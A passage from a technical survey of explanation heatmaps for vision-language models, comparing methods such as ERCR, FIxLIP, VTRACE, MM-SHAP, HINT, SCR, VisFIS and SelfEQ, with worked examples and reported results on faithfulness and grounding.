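| Gain after inserting the top 30% | 2.792 | 2.825 |

A drop of 1.205 in the natural logarithm of the word's probability divides that probability by about 3.3, while a drop of 0.942 divides it by about 2.6. ERCR also beat TAM at every reported level on three InternVL models.

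This is better evidence of faithfulness than the IoU scores, and ERCR does not optimise either test. But the tests cover only words that match an object in the COCO annotations, so they can't confirm that the large improvement on function words is faithful. They also depend only on how the pixels rank by heat, so a map can lose more than half of its heat inside an object and still do well if the most important pixels still rank highest.

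### ConsensusDrop: two rankings of the same patches

ERCR compares maps made in the same way for different words or image sizes. *ConsensusDrop* (Parikh, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of score for the same patches, with the aim of making models faster. LLaVA-1.5-7B, which answers questions about images, turns each image into 576 patch tokens, and its language model runs faster if most of them are dropped beforehand.

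One score is the attention from the vision encoder's class token to each patch, which is the same for every question. The other is the language model's attention from the text to each patch. Parikh and colleagues selected the top patches by one score, then replaced the lowest-ranked of these with top patches by the other. Across six benchmarks, this improved accuracy whichever score they started with, and whether they kept a quarter of the patches or half.

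But the two scores were not equally useful. A further experiment varied the share of patches replaced, with a budget of 128 tokens. The figures are F1 scores on POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that aren't in the picture.

| Share replaced | Vision ranking, corrected by text attention | Text-attention ranking, corrected by vision |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 83.8 | 80.4 |
| 30% | 82.9 | 81.3 |
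| 50% | 81.7 | 82.2 |

The vision ranking did best with few corrections, and the text-attention ranking with many. Parikh and colleagues conclude that vision should provide the basic ranking and text attention a small number of corrections. They also write that starting from vision was better at every replacement rate, but on POPE starting from text attention was better at 50%. The difference should be small at that rate, because half the patches in each selection then come from each ranking.

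Their final method adds the two scores, with a weight of 0.7 on vision. On POPE this scored 85.1, compared with 83.0 for equal weights and 82.0 for a weight of 0.3. They tried no weight above 0.7 in this comparison, so a higher weight could work better. On TextVQA, where the answer depends on writing in the image, the 0.7 weight scored slightly lower than the other two, at 55.1 compared with 55.4 for both.

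"Consensus" in the title therefore means that the two scores are combined into one ranking, not that the two maps become more alike. The benchmark measures whether the model still answers correctly with fewer patches. This can expose a ranking that discards necessary evidence, but it can't establish that either score explains an answer. A ranking that ignores the question can still do well if it keeps the main objects, because those can be enough to answer many different questions.

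### Learn to Rank: a few steps on the deletion test itself

Unlike these methods, *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) adjusts heatmaps for image classifiers according to what happens when the highlighted regions are removed. It trains a separate network, AHA, to draw heatmaps that give a small area under the deletion curve and a large area under the insertion curve.

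Gradient descent can't optimise these areas directly, because they depend on sorting. A slight change in a score either leaves the order of the pixels as it was or makes two of them swap places. AHA replaces the sorted list with a table of soft assignments. If aᵢ is the score of region i and pⱼ is the ideal value for rank j, the table starts from

Lᵢⱼ = −(aᵢ − pⱼ)²

so a region fits a rank well if its score is close to that rank's value. Repeated rescaling makes every row and column of the table sum to 1. Instead of being first or second, a region might then be 70% first and 30% second, and these shares change smoothly with the scores. Adding up the shares for the first k ranks gives a soft mask for deleting the top k regions.

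AHA normally produces a heatmap in a single pass. Schinagl and colleagues can also refine the heatmap for a test image by updating the last part of the network for a few gradient steps on that image's deletion and insertion curves. Three steps raised the area under the insertion curve from 0.611 to 0.649 and lowered the area under the deletion curve from 0.138 to 0.121, but increased the time per image from 0.016 to 0.547 seconds.

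As with M2IB, improvement on the quantity a method optimises is weak evidence. Schinagl and colleagues also tested the unrefined maps on other measures, including object outlines, and the maps did well. One informative test of the refinement steps used AHA to explain a classifier related to the one it had learned to explain. Refinement raised insertion minus deletion from 0.650 to 0.739, above the 0.715 of a version trained for the second classifier. On MAS, a related measure that also takes the size of the scores into account, refinement raised the result only from 0.417 to 0.427, below the trained version's 0.471. When the two classifiers were swapped, refinement closed the gap on both measures. Some of the improvement therefore carries over to a different measure, but not reliably.

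### A white circle on the sunglasses

The most useful demonstration of refinement uses a planted shortcut. Schinagl and colleagues retrained a classifier after adding a small white circle to every training photograph of sunglasses. Its accuracy on sunglasses with the circle rose to 100%. AHA had been trained to explain the original classifier, on images without the circle. Its first heatmap highlighted ordinary features of the class, but over five refinement steps on the retrained classifier, the highlighting moved to the circle.

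The objectives differ in how they would treat this shortcut. If a multimodal model had learned it, highlighting the circle would lower the IoU for the word "sunglasses". IteRPrimE might highlight the circle in its first round, then hide it and highlight the glasses, which would improve the IoU but obscure the shortcut. ERCR's averaging would probably keep the circle, since it is visible at every image size, but subtraction could remove it if an earlier word had also highlighted it. ConsensusDrop's accuracy test would favour keeping the circle, but would not show that it was the reason for the answer.

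Deleting image regions can identify it only if the model's prediction depends on the image. In a case like the pneumonia example, where the prediction depended mostly on the text, a deletion objective would have little to optimise unless it also deleted words.

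## FIxLIP and VTRACE: measuring what words and regions contribute

An image map and a text map can be unequal simply because the model relied on one input more than the other. FIxLIP and VTRACE measure this balance, and neither includes a term that increases agreement between the maps. FIxLIP explains the similarity scores of CLIP-style models through pairs of words and image regions. VTRACE explains models that write out their reasoning by ranking image patches and words on a single scale.

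### Splitting a similarity score into pairs

Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) present FIxLIP in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*. FIxLIP hides random sets of image patches and text tokens, records CLIP's similarity each time, and fits a simple formula to the results. For a set M of visible parts, the formula predicts a similarity of

v̂(M) = e₀ + Σ eᵢ + Σ eᵢⱼ

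The constant e₀ is the predicted score with everything hidden. Each visible part i adds its own effect eᵢ, and each pair of visible parts adds eᵢⱼ. A pair can be a word and a patch, two words, or two patches.

FIxLIP chooses the effects that minimise the average squared error over random masks, where each part is visible independently with probability p. The resulting pair effects are weighted Banzhaf interactions. The interaction between a word and a patch can depend on which other parts are visible, so the index averages it over all combinations of those parts, weighting each combination by its probability under the same masking.

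Shapley values weight every number of visible parts equally, so nearly empty inputs count as much as nearly complete ones. But with 60 parts and p = 0.7, almost all of FIxLIP's masks leave between 35 and 49 parts visible. This keeps the inputs closer to CLIP's training data, since a picture with most of its patches missing may be unrecognisable.

### One word and two regions

Suppose the caption is the single word "dog" and the image has two regions, the dog's head and its body. CLIP gives these similarities:

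| Visible regions | "dog" hidden | "dog" visible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Head | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Body | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Head and body | 0.10 | 0.26 |

With the body hidden, the interaction between "dog" and the head is 0.24 − 0.12 − 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.12. With the body visible, it is 0.26 − 0.22 − 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.04, because the body already shows a dog. At p = 0.5 the two cases have equal weight, so the weighted Banzhaf interaction is their average, 0.08. The same calculation gives 0.06 for "dog" and the body, and −0.04 for the head and the body, which are partly redundant.

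The best fit also has a constant of 0.09 and single effects of 0.04 for the word and 0.02 for each region. With everything visible, all the terms in the fit add up to 0.27, while the true score is 0.26. The formula is off by 0.01 on each of the eight scores because it has no term for the three parts acting together.

Raising p to 0.7 reduces the error on the full input to about 0.002 and increases the error on the empty input to about 0.027. It also lowers the interaction between "dog" and the head to 0.064, since the body is visible more often. Both values are valid but describe different conditions, so a FIxLIP result should include its p.

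FIxLIP can also produce ordinary heatmaps by adding p times the sum of each part's interactions to that part's effect. At p = 0.5, the word gets 0.11, the head 0.04 and the body 0.03. The word scores higher than both regions together because the similarity rises only when the word is visible, whereas either region can largely replace the other. These unequal maps are correct, but colouring each one relative to its own maximum would make "dog" and the head look equally important, so Baniecki and colleagues recommend a joint scale for comparing the maps.

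### Two million scores for one explanation

CLIP encodes the image and the text separately, so sampling takes little computation. For example, FIxLIP might mask the image in 1,000 ways and the caption in 1,000 ways, encode each version once, and compute the similarity of every image-caption pair. This gives a million scores from 2,000 encoder runs. The scores are not independent, because each masked image appears in 1,000 of them. Baniecki and colleagues prove a bound under which the estimate of the fitting error could, in the worst case, be only as precise as one from 500 independent scores.

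Each explanation used about two million scores. The shared sampling made the model's computation more than 20 times faster and the whole procedure about five times faster.

The number of pairs also adds computation. An image of 196 patches and a caption of 30 tokens form 25,425 pairs. For models of this size, FIxLIP first scores each patch and token individually and keeps the top 72, which leaves 2,556 pairs. This step could drop a patch whose positive and negative interactions cancel out.

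### The pointing game and the faithfulness tests

For their pointing game, Baniecki and colleagues combined four ImageNet photographs, such as those of a banana, a cat, a tractor and a ball, into one picture and wrote a text naming one to four of the objects. An interaction counts as correct if it is positive between a word and the object it names, or negative between a word and any other object. The score is the total absolute value of the correct interactions divided by the total absolute value of all interactions.

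| Method | 1 object named | 2 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Shapley values, single parts | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| XCLIP | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| FIxLIP, p = 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

With four objects, Grad-ECLIP scored close to the random baseline of 0.25. A single image map can highlight the banana and the cat but can't show which word goes with which object. The test is somewhat one-sided because it grades pairs, which Grad-ECLIP doesn't produce. It also assumes that CLIP links each word to the right object. FIxLIP scored 0.89 to 0.90 when it explained SigLIP-2, a newer model of the same kind, so the result depends on the model as well as the method.

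XCLIP, which estimates only the interactions between words and image patches, scored highest in the game with two or more objects but did poorly on insertion and deletion. Baniecki and colleagues attribute both results to XCLIP leaving out the effects of single words or patches and the interactions within the text or within the image. FIxLIP did best on insertion and deletion, and found parts of the input whose removal raised the similarity.

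Another test used 1,000 new masks for each of 1,000 photograph–caption pairs to check whether an explanation ranked CLIP's scores correctly. Methods such as Grad-ECLIP had a rank correlation of about 0.5. The best version of FIxLIP was always the one whose p matched that of the test masks, as expected of a method fitted to such masks. The pairs were the 1,000 that CLIP rated most similar, so these tests provide little evidence about captions that don't fit their photographs.

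One of the paper's examples shows why measuring the link between a word and an image region can be more useful than improving it. The strongest interaction is between the word "doll" and an image patch containing the printed word "dollar". A method that moved the highlighting onto a doll would have removed the most informative part of the explanation.

### Following evidence through written reasoning

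When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, a region of the image can affect the answer through words the model has already written. VTRACE, from *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, September 2026), follows these indirect routes. It starts by building a matrix W of direct contributions between tokens, including image patches, words of the question and words the model wrote. An entry is large if the later token attends to the earlier one and the information it receives points in the same direction as its own update. Before computing the entries, VTRACE subtracts the average contribution of all image patches from each patch's contribution, and does the same for the words of the prompt, to isolate what is specific to each token.

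It then adds up all routes of every length. If Ŵ is W divided by its largest entry, the total is

R = γŴ + γ²Ŵ² + γ³Ŵ³ + … = (I − γŴ)⁻¹ − I

The factor γ sets the weight of longer routes and is 1 by default. Suppose a patch contributes 0.1 directly to the answer and 0.5 to the word "badge", which contributes 0.8 to the answer. The patch's total is then 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5. The sum ends because influence only runs from earlier tokens to later ones, unlike in the dog-and-sofa example, where the updates could repeat forever.

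In one example, the evidence was a police officer's cap. It ranked 164th of 176 patches by direct contributions, 51st by the strongest single route, and 2nd by the sum of all routes.

An early token has more possible routes to the answer than a late one, so a high score may partly reflect position. Yuan and colleagues tested image patches and question words separately, and longer routes improved insertion and deletion results for both. This suggests that the extra credit is not just an effect of the image coming first.

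### Matching the image's share

Attribution methods for text models tend to rank words above image patches. When the model correctly counted two dogs, two earlier methods ranked no image patches among their top ten tokens. VTRACE corrects the image and text totals by running the model three more times, with the image, the text or both replaced by padding, and measuring how far the log-probability of the written response falls.

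Suppose it falls by 30 without the image, by 50 without the text and by 60 without either. By the same two-player Shapley calculation as in the pneumonia example, the image contributes 20, one third of the total, and the text contributes 40. If the uncorrected scores add up to 5 for the image and 95 for the text, VTRACE multiplies every image score by 9.5. This raises the image total to 47.5, half the text total, to match the measured contributions. The order of the patches stays the same.

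VTRACE skips this correction if either contribution, or either sum of scores, is zero or negative. If a model ignored the image, the image's contribution would be zero, so the image map would keep its uncorrected scores, even though this is the case where reducing them matters most. A tiny positive contribution, by contrast, would reduce those scores almost to zero.

### Tests of VTRACE

Yuan and colleagues compared VTRACE with seven methods on six visual reasoning benchmarks, using Qwen3-VL-8B. The baselines included attention rollout, a gradient method, a method that replaces input words, and FlashTrace, which follows a limited number of reasoning steps. All methods explained the same fixed response. When image patches and words were ranked together, VTRACE beat the best baseline by 7.1% on average insertion score and 18.0% on deletion score. It also led on both correct and incorrect answers.

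The ablation shows where the gain comes from.

| Version | Image only: insertion | Image only: deletion | Image and text: insertion | Image and text: deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full VTRACE | 0.631 | 0.327 | 0.610 | 0.187 |
| Without subtracting averages | 0.625 | 0.340 | 0.599 | 0.200 |
| Direct contributions only | 0.578 | 0.362 | 0.470 | 0.273 |
| Without matching the image's share | 0.631 | 0.327 | 0.602 | 0.200 |

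Adding up indirect routes helps far more than matching the image's share. The small gain from matching is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the correction and the test both measure how likely the same response is when parts of the input are missing.

Other methods slightly outperformed VTRACE in some comparisons. On InternVL3.5-8B, attention rollout had a better image insertion score for visual puzzles (0.622 versus 0.617), and FlashTrace had a better joint deletion score on MMStar (0.101 versus 0.103).

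### How much models rely on the image

*MM-SHAP*, by Parcalabescu and Frank, measures how much a model relies on the image and how much on the text, using the Shapley values of individual tokens. It adds up the absolute values for each modality and reports each sum as a share of the total. Unlike the drop in accuracy when an input is removed, this measure doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. The accuracy test can mislead because a model that correctly rejects a mismatched caption may also reject it when the image is blank. Its accuracy would then stay the same, suggesting that it never used the image.

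The text's share differed across the three kinds of model tested. On matching photographs and captions from MS COCO, it was 50.3% for CLIP, 35.5% for LXMERT, and between 56.6% and 64.1% for four versions of ALBEF. For LXMERT, it rose to 62.8% when the captions did not match the photographs. A method that fixed the balance between image and text in advance would therefore be wrong for some models, and for some captions given to the same model.

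MM-SHAP adds up the absolute values of contributions, whereas VTRACE's shares measure net effect. If one patch raises the output by 0.2 and another lowers it by 0.2, MM-SHAP counts 0.4 for the image, although the two effects cancel. A high image share under MM-SHAP therefore doesn't guarantee that the image changed the answer much.

In *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2024) applied the measure to four text-generating models from 2023 and 2024. On VQA questions, text accounted for 85% of the contribution to the answer in mPLUG-Owl3, 87% in BakLLaVA, 89% in LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna and 97% in LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral. They used 100 random samples per dataset.

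The text includes the question, and nobody could answer "What colour is the street paint?" from the photograph without knowing what to look for, so these figures do not mean that the image supplied only 3% to 15% of the evidence. The same models relied more on the image when they explained their answers than when they gave them, and the text's share fell by 1 to 30 percentage points. An image map for the explanation can therefore show evidence that contributed little to the answer.

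Newer studies still find heavy reliance on text. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) computed Shapley values for six video-language models on four datasets and found that video frames consistently contributed too little compared with text. Adding answer options to the multiple-choice questions increased the video's contribution, so the balance also depends on the task. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) compared the accuracy of six open models with and without the image. It did not run the no-image test on proprietary models, so its evidence on reliance covers only the open ones.

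### Evidence the model did not use

Suppose a model is shown a photograph of a yellow banana and asked "What colour is the banana?", and it answers "yellow" from the question alone. The text map highlights the word "banana". A refinement method could make the image map agree by highlighting the fruit, and the result would score well against a human outline. But if the model still answers "yellow" when the fruit is covered or replaced with a green one, the refined map highlights evidence the model did not use. The correct image map is blank, and its disagreement with the text map is useful because it shows that the model did not rely on the image.

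Similarly, when Parcalabescu and Frank asked BakLLaVA whether a sentence matched an image, it rejected every sentence in the benchmark, including the correct ones. A neat heatmap over the relevant object would suggest that the model had checked the image, even though it gave the same answer every time.

*Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) measures this problem by comparing a model's answer with the one it would give from the text alone. The image gets credit only if it moves the model away from that answer. This detects a model that says "yellow" for a green banana. With a yellow banana, however, the image gets no credit even if the model used it, because it only confirms what the text suggested. The measure can distinguish a model that uses the image from one that ignores it only when the image contradicts the expected answer.

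Removing only the image can also understate its contribution, because the output changes little when the text carries the same information. A blank image map would be wrong in that case. VTRACE adds a run with both inputs masked, which reveals the large drop from losing both, and uses Shapley values to divide that drop between image and text.

### What replaces the missing input

All these shares depend on what replaces the hidden parts of the input. FIxLIP sets hidden patches to zero after normalisation, which amounts to a flat average colour, and stops the text encoder from attending to hidden words. MM-SHAP sets patches to zero and replaces words with a special mask token. VTRACE estimates the shares with padding but tests its maps with blurred image regions. A different replacement can change the result severalfold, as in the brain-tumour study by Swift and colleagues, so shares from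 different papers are not directly comparable.

An unfamiliar replacement can also change a model's output for reasons unrelated to the lost evidence. If replacing the photograph with padding makes the written response less likely, VTRACE attributes that drop to the image, even if any ordinary photograph would have produced the same response. Using a different real photograph as the replacement is a useful second check because it keeps the input close to the training data.

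The three methods need very different amounts of computation. VTRACE needs one run of the model to build its matrix and three to match the shares, and its median time for a full response was 0.26 seconds. At around 3,000 tokens it used 31 GB of memory. MM-SHAP needs twice as many runs as there are tokens, plus one, which is 81 runs for a typical input of 40 tokens. That took about 3 seconds for CLIP and 15 for LXMERT on an older graphics card. With so few samples, the scores for a single input are rough, and Parcalabescu and Frank used ten times as many for their individual examples. FIxLIP needs the most computation, and its experiments took about 16 days on a cluster with 16 A100 graphics processors.

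## Visual question answering: random cues helped about as much as human ones

A model that answers "yellow" for every banana has learned a pattern in language, and its image map may highlight nothing useful. Retraining the model until its map highlights the regions people consider relevant may help. This is agreement in the third sense, but it changes the model as well as the map. Two methods published in 2019, HINT and SCR, raised accuracy by seven to ten points this way. A year later, another group obtained the same gains using random maps instead of human ones.

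Both methods used VQA-CPv2, a dataset designed to expose reliance on language patterns. It rearranges the questions of an earlier dataset, VQA v2, so that the most common answers differ between training and test. For example, the most common answer to questions that begin "What sport" might be "tennis" in training and "volleyball" in the test.

These experiments used a model called UpDn. An object detector finds up to 36 objects in a photograph and describes each with a list of numbers called its features. UpDn weights the objects according to the question, then predicts an answer. Its image map therefore has one score per object instead of one per patch.

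### HINT: ranking objects as people do

Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, used maps from a study in which people sharpened parts of a blurred photograph until they could answer a question about it. These maps covered only about 6% of the VQA data. HINT gives object k a human importance score of

sₖ = E_in / (E_in + E_out)

where E_in is the average value of the human map inside the object's box and E_out the average outside it.

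The model's own score for the object, αₖ, is the gradient of the correct answer's score with respect to the object's features, added up over those features. The human and model scores are on different scales, so HINT compares only their rankings:

L = Σ |αᵢ − αⱼ| + λ L_task

The sum covers every pair of objects that the model and the person rank in opposite orders, and L_task is the usual loss for answering the question. Suppose the question is whether a boy hit a ball, and a person ranks the ball first, the boy second and a fence third. If the model's scores are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, only the ball and the boy are in the wrong order, so the first term is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3.

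HINT raised accuracy on VQA-CPv2 from 39.49% to 46.73%. Applying the same ranking loss to UpDn's attention weights instead of its gradients did not help (39.37%). Selvaraju and colleagues explain that later layers may not use what the model attends to. When they hid objects one at a time, the effect on the answer had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the gradient scores but only 0.10 with the attention weights.

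For captioning models, people also judged HINT's maps more reasonable in 49.9% of comparisons and the original model's in 33.1%.

### SCR: making wrong answers less sensitive to the right object

Self-critical reasoning (SCR) addresses a problem that HINT leaves open. When asked "What is the man eating?", a model may highlight a banana in the image as evidence for "banana" but still answer "hot dog", because hot dogs are more common in the training data. The banana region may even raise the score for "hot dog".

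Wu and Mooney (2019), in *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering*, start with a set of six objects that should include the relevant one. They choose these objects using human maps, the nouns in people's written explanations, or the nouns in the question and answer. With the last two sources, the method aims to make the image map agree with a text.

Let S(a, v) be the gradient-based importance of object v for answer a. The first loss is

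L₁ = min over i in I of Σⱼ max(0, S(correct, j) − S(correct, i))

where j runs over the objects outside the set. The loss is zero if at least one object in the set matters as much as every object outside it. The object that gives the minimum, v*, then enters a second loss:

L₂ = Σₐ w(a) [S(a, v*) − S(correct, v*)]

This sum covers up to five wrong answers that the model ranks above the correct one. The weight w(a) is small for near-synonyms such as "cow" and "cattle". If the banana has an importance of 0.6 for "hot dog" and 0.4 for "banana", the loss pushes its importance for "hot dog" down relative to its importance for "banana".

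SCR raised accuracy from 39.7% to 49.45% with written explanations, to 49.17% with human maps, and to 48.47% with nouns from the question and answer. The first loss alone raised it to 47.8% with written explanations.

The sets based on question and answer nouns contained only 57% of the objects chosen from written explanations and 54% of those chosen from human maps, yet gave almost the same accuracy. Most of the gain came from yes/no questions, where accuracy rose from 42.7% to 72.36% with written explanations. On questions with numerical answers, which often require counting objects, it fell from 11.9% to 10.93%.

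### Training on the wrong regions

In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) repeated the training with cues that should not have helped. They made "irrelevant" cues by replacing each human score s with 1 − s, which reverses the ranking. They made random cues by drawing each score uniformly between 0 and 1, either once or again in every epoch (pass through the training data). HINT's human cues came from the blurred-photograph study and SCR's from written explanations. The figures are average accuracies on VQA-CPv2 over five runs.

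| Cues | HINT, test | HINT, training | SCR, test | SCR, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (UpDn) | 40.1 | 84.0 | 40.1 | 84.0 |
| Human | 48.2 | 73.9 | 49.1 | 75.9 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 71.2 | 49.2 | 75.7 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 72.0 | 49.1 | 70.0 |
| Random, redrawn each epoch | 48.1 | 71.9 | 49.2 | 69.6 |

The choice of cues changed test accuracy by at most 0.2 points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Random cues that change every epoch can't teach a model where to look. With such cues, HINT's average ranking loss is lowest when all objects have the same importance.

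Shrestha and colleagues also measured grounding, or whether the model based its answers on the relevant regions. They calculated the share of correct answers for which the model's most important object was not among the three most relevant in the human cues. With human cues, this share was 70.24% for HINT and 80.22% for SCR, lower in both cases than with irrelevant or random cues, so human cues did improve the maps somewhat. For HINT, the rank correlation with human scores was 0.10 with human cues, about 0.05 with random ones and 0.01 for plain UpDn, but the closer agreement brought no extra accuracy.

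### Forgetting the usual answer

Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the extra losses work as regularisation, keeping the model from fitting its training data too closely. In VQA-CPv2, "no" is more common than "yes" in the training set but less common in the test set. Anything that weakens the model's tendency to answer "no" therefore raises test accuracy, whether or not the model uses the image better.

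Training accuracy fell by 8 to 14 points, which supports this reading. So do the results on VQA v2, where the usual answers stay the same between training and test. Every version of HINT and SCR scored between 59.1% and 61.5% on it, below plain UpDn's 64.4%. Selvaraju and colleagues reported a small gain on VQA v2, but they had continued ordinary training on all its questions, including those without human maps.

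As a further test, Shrestha and colleagues replaced the map losses with a penalty that uses no maps at all:

L = BCE(p, correct answers) + λ BCE(p, 0)

Here p holds the model's scores for all possible answers, and BCE is binary cross-entropy, a standard loss for judging each answer as right or wrong. The second term penalises every score above zero, including the correct answer's. This penalty gave a test accuracy of 48.9% when applied to a fixed 1% of the training questions and 48.2% when applied to all of them.

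In theory, the loss applied to all questions is lowest when every score shrinks by the same factor, which would leave the top answer unchanged. The gain must therefore come from how the brief extra training disrupts the model's learned patterns before the loss reaches its minimum.

SCR's overall accuracy was similar with human and random cues, but the results differed by question type. On questions that were neither yes/no nor numerical, SCR scored 48.0% with human cues and 45.1% with random ones, compared with 47.2% for plain UpDn. On yes/no questions, random cues did better, with 74.7% against 70.3% for human cues. The written explanations may therefore have prevented some of the accuracy loss that random cues caused on the first group, though the significance tests covered only overall accuracy. For HINT, the gap between human and random cues on that group was 0.6 points.

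### VisFIS: a method that needed the human maps

*VisFIS* (2022), by Ying, Hase and Bansal, describes a later method that passed the random-map test. VisFIS adds four goals to ordinary training. The model should answer correctly when given only the objects people marked as important, and have low confidence when given only the others. Its answer should have a small gradient with respect to the unimportant objects, and its importance scores should match the human ones.

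Answer frequencies again differed between training and test data. CLEVR-XAI contains computer-drawn scenes whose relevant regions are known exactly, GQA contains photographs with generated questions, and VQA-HAT uses the maps from the blurred-photograph study.

| Training of UpDn | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No maps | 36.80 | 31.80 | 28.76 |
| HINT | 37.96 | 31.99 | 27.38 |
| SCR | 37.31 | 31.61 | 28.26 |
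| VisFIS, human maps | 43.78 | 34.88 | 31.21 |
| VisFIS, random maps | 33.28 | 29.93 | 27.51 |

With random maps, VisFIS did worse than training without maps on all three datasets, so its gains depended on the human information. HINT and SCR made little difference here. The VQA-HAT figures leave out yes/no and number questions, so a model could not raise them by answering "no" less often.

Ying and colleagues also used random maps for one goal at a time on CLEVR-XAI. Accuracy fell from 43.78% to 36.70% with random maps for the goal of answering from the marked objects alone, and to 39.58% with random maps for the goal of matching the importance scores. With random maps for the gradient goal, accuracy was 44.20%, so that goal did not need human maps.

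Even here, higher accuracy did not mean closer agreement with people. The rank correlation between model and human importance was 0.29 without maps and 0.23 with the full method. Training only to match the scores raised it to 0.37 but gave an accuracy of 41.61%, lower than the full method's.

Among the more faithful explanations, the answer was correct about 90% of the time for those that matched human maps best, and roughly 12.5% of the time for those that matched worst. Among unfaithful explanations, agreement with human maps had essentially no relationship with accuracy.

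### Questions whose objects were missing

Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, argue that earlier experiments gave such methods little chance to work. If the object detector mistakes a cow for a horse, training the model to rely on that region teaches it to answer "cow" from the features of a horse. On GQA, the features correctly represented all the relevant objects for only 30% of the training questions and 26% to 27% of the test questions. Relevant objects are usually chosen by how much their boxes overlap with the marked region, and this method selected an average of 5.4 objects per question when only 2.6 had the right content.

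They removed questions with missing information from the test set, but kept the training questions and added the missing objects or corrected the wrong ones. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to UpDn trained on the same features without the method. The test questions again had different answer frequencies from the training questions.

| Method | Original training, all test questions | Original training, complete questions only | Corrected training, complete questions only |
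|---|---|---|---|
| HINT | −1.4 | −1.1 | +1.6 |
| SCR | −0.3 | +0.2 | +1.8 |
| Attention alignment | −0.9 | −0.7 | +3.6 |
| VisFIS | +0.9 | +1.7 | +6.3 |

Removing incomplete questions from the test changed little. Gains were larger once the training features were also corrected. Even without any of the four methods, these corrections raised UpDn's accuracy on complete questions from 55.9% to 62.5%.

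Reich and Schultz did not report training with random cues, so their results don't rule out regularisation as the cause of the smaller gains. They compared relevant objects chosen by overlap with objects chosen by content, using the same corrected features. The more accurate choice added 2.4 points for VisFIS and 2.2 for attention alignment, but only 0.7 for HINT and 0.4 for SCR. This suggests that VisFIS and attention alignment benefit from what the cues contain, but the evidence for HINT and SCR is weak.

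The benefits also varied with the model and dataset. With LXMERT, a stronger model, HINT lowered accuracy by 2.2 points under the corrected conditions, SCR barely changed it, and VisFIS raised it by 2.8 points. On VQA-HAT, the corrections brought no consistent benefit. They were harder to apply there because the images have labels for only 80 kinds of object and the questions refer to objects less directly.

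### Replacing attention after training

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Attention in Reasoning*, tested whether attention matters in an UpDn model already trained to answer questions. Replacing its attention weights with random ones lowered accuracy by 7.39 points, while using weights based on the objects needed for each question raised it by 8.00 points.

Where the model attends therefore affects its answers, but this doesn't contradict the random-cue experiment. Chen and colleagues changed the attention of a finished model, whereas Shrestha and colleagues changed the target during training. A model can depend on its attention even if a particular training loss fails to improve that attention. The correct weights also gave the model information about each question that it would not normally have.

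Training results in the same study were less uniform. On a GQA test set, supervision with human-like attention lowered UpDn's accuracy from 52.31% to 50.58%, while a method that supervised both the attention and the type of operation at each reasoning step raised it to 54.10%. On a second GQA test set, supervising only the attention or only the operations made accuracy lower than the original model's.

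### The random-map control

The random-cue experiment is a control for any method that trains a model's heatmaps, including newer ones that make the maps agree across paraphrases or fit them to written reasoning. Researchers should repeat the training with random maps and the same loss, loss weight and number of steps. If accuracy rises just as much, the content of the original maps did not cause the gain.

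Shuffling human maps between examples gives a stricter control than using uniform random numbers. Human maps tend to highlight connected areas and to favour certain places, such as the centre of a photograph. Shuffling keeps these features but breaks the link between each map and its question.

Studies that use random maps as a control should also include a model trained without maps, because wrong maps can hurt performance. On CLEVR-XAI, VisFIS scored 10.5 points higher with human maps than with random ones, but only 7.0 points higher than with no maps. For HINT on VQA-CPv2, human maps beat random ones by 0.1 points and no maps by 8.1. Shrestha and colleagues also recommend reporting training accuracy, since a model that uses the image properly should be able to improve on the test set without doing much worse on its training data.

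*GazeAct* (2026) made a similar comparison in robots that learn to handle objects, training their attention on either recordings of where people looked or artificial gaze maps. The artificial maps improved some tasks, but real gaze gave the highest success rate on every task. Giving the attention loss a low weight helped on all tasks, but a very high weight reduced success to below that of robots trained without gaze.

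## SelfEQ: training a model to give paraphrases the same heatmap

HINT and VisFIS rely on people to mark which parts of a photograph matter. SelfEQ (Self-consistency EQuivalence Tuning) instead uses a second wording of the same phrase. *Improved Visual Grounding through Self-Consistent Explanations* (He, Cascante-Bonilla et al., 2024) starts from ALBEF, the model behind IteRPrimE's heatmaps. In one of the paper's photographs, ALBEF's Grad-CAM map highlights a frisbee when the text is "frisbee" but misses it when the text is "disc". SelfEQ fine-tunes the model to give the same map for both words, which is agreement in the second sense.

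Vicuna-13B, an open language model, writes the paraphrases by replacing the name of the main object in a phrase with a synonym and keeping the other words unchanged. If the training text is a caption for a whole photograph, Vicuna first splits it into short phrases about single objects.

### Pulling two maps together without flattening them

Let G be the Grad-CAM map for the original phrase and G′ the map for its paraphrase, each with N cells. The first part of the loss is their average squared difference:

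L_sim = (1/N) Σᵢ (Gᵢ − G′ᵢ)²

This is also zero if both maps are blank, or if every phrase gets the same map. In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), a medical model trained only for consistency between paraphrases similarly learned to give the same answer to every question. Adding a loss for accuracy prevented this, and rewording then changed the model's answers 69.6% less often than before training.

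He and colleagues add a term that keeps the maps bright where at least one of them already is. It applies to a region of interest, made up of the cells where Gᵢ + G′ᵢ is at least k, which they set to 0.8. If μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of G inside that region, and μ′ and σ′ those of G′, then

L_cst = σ + σ′ + max(0, k/2 − μ) + max(0, k/2 − μ′)

L_SelfEQ = L_sim + λ L_cst

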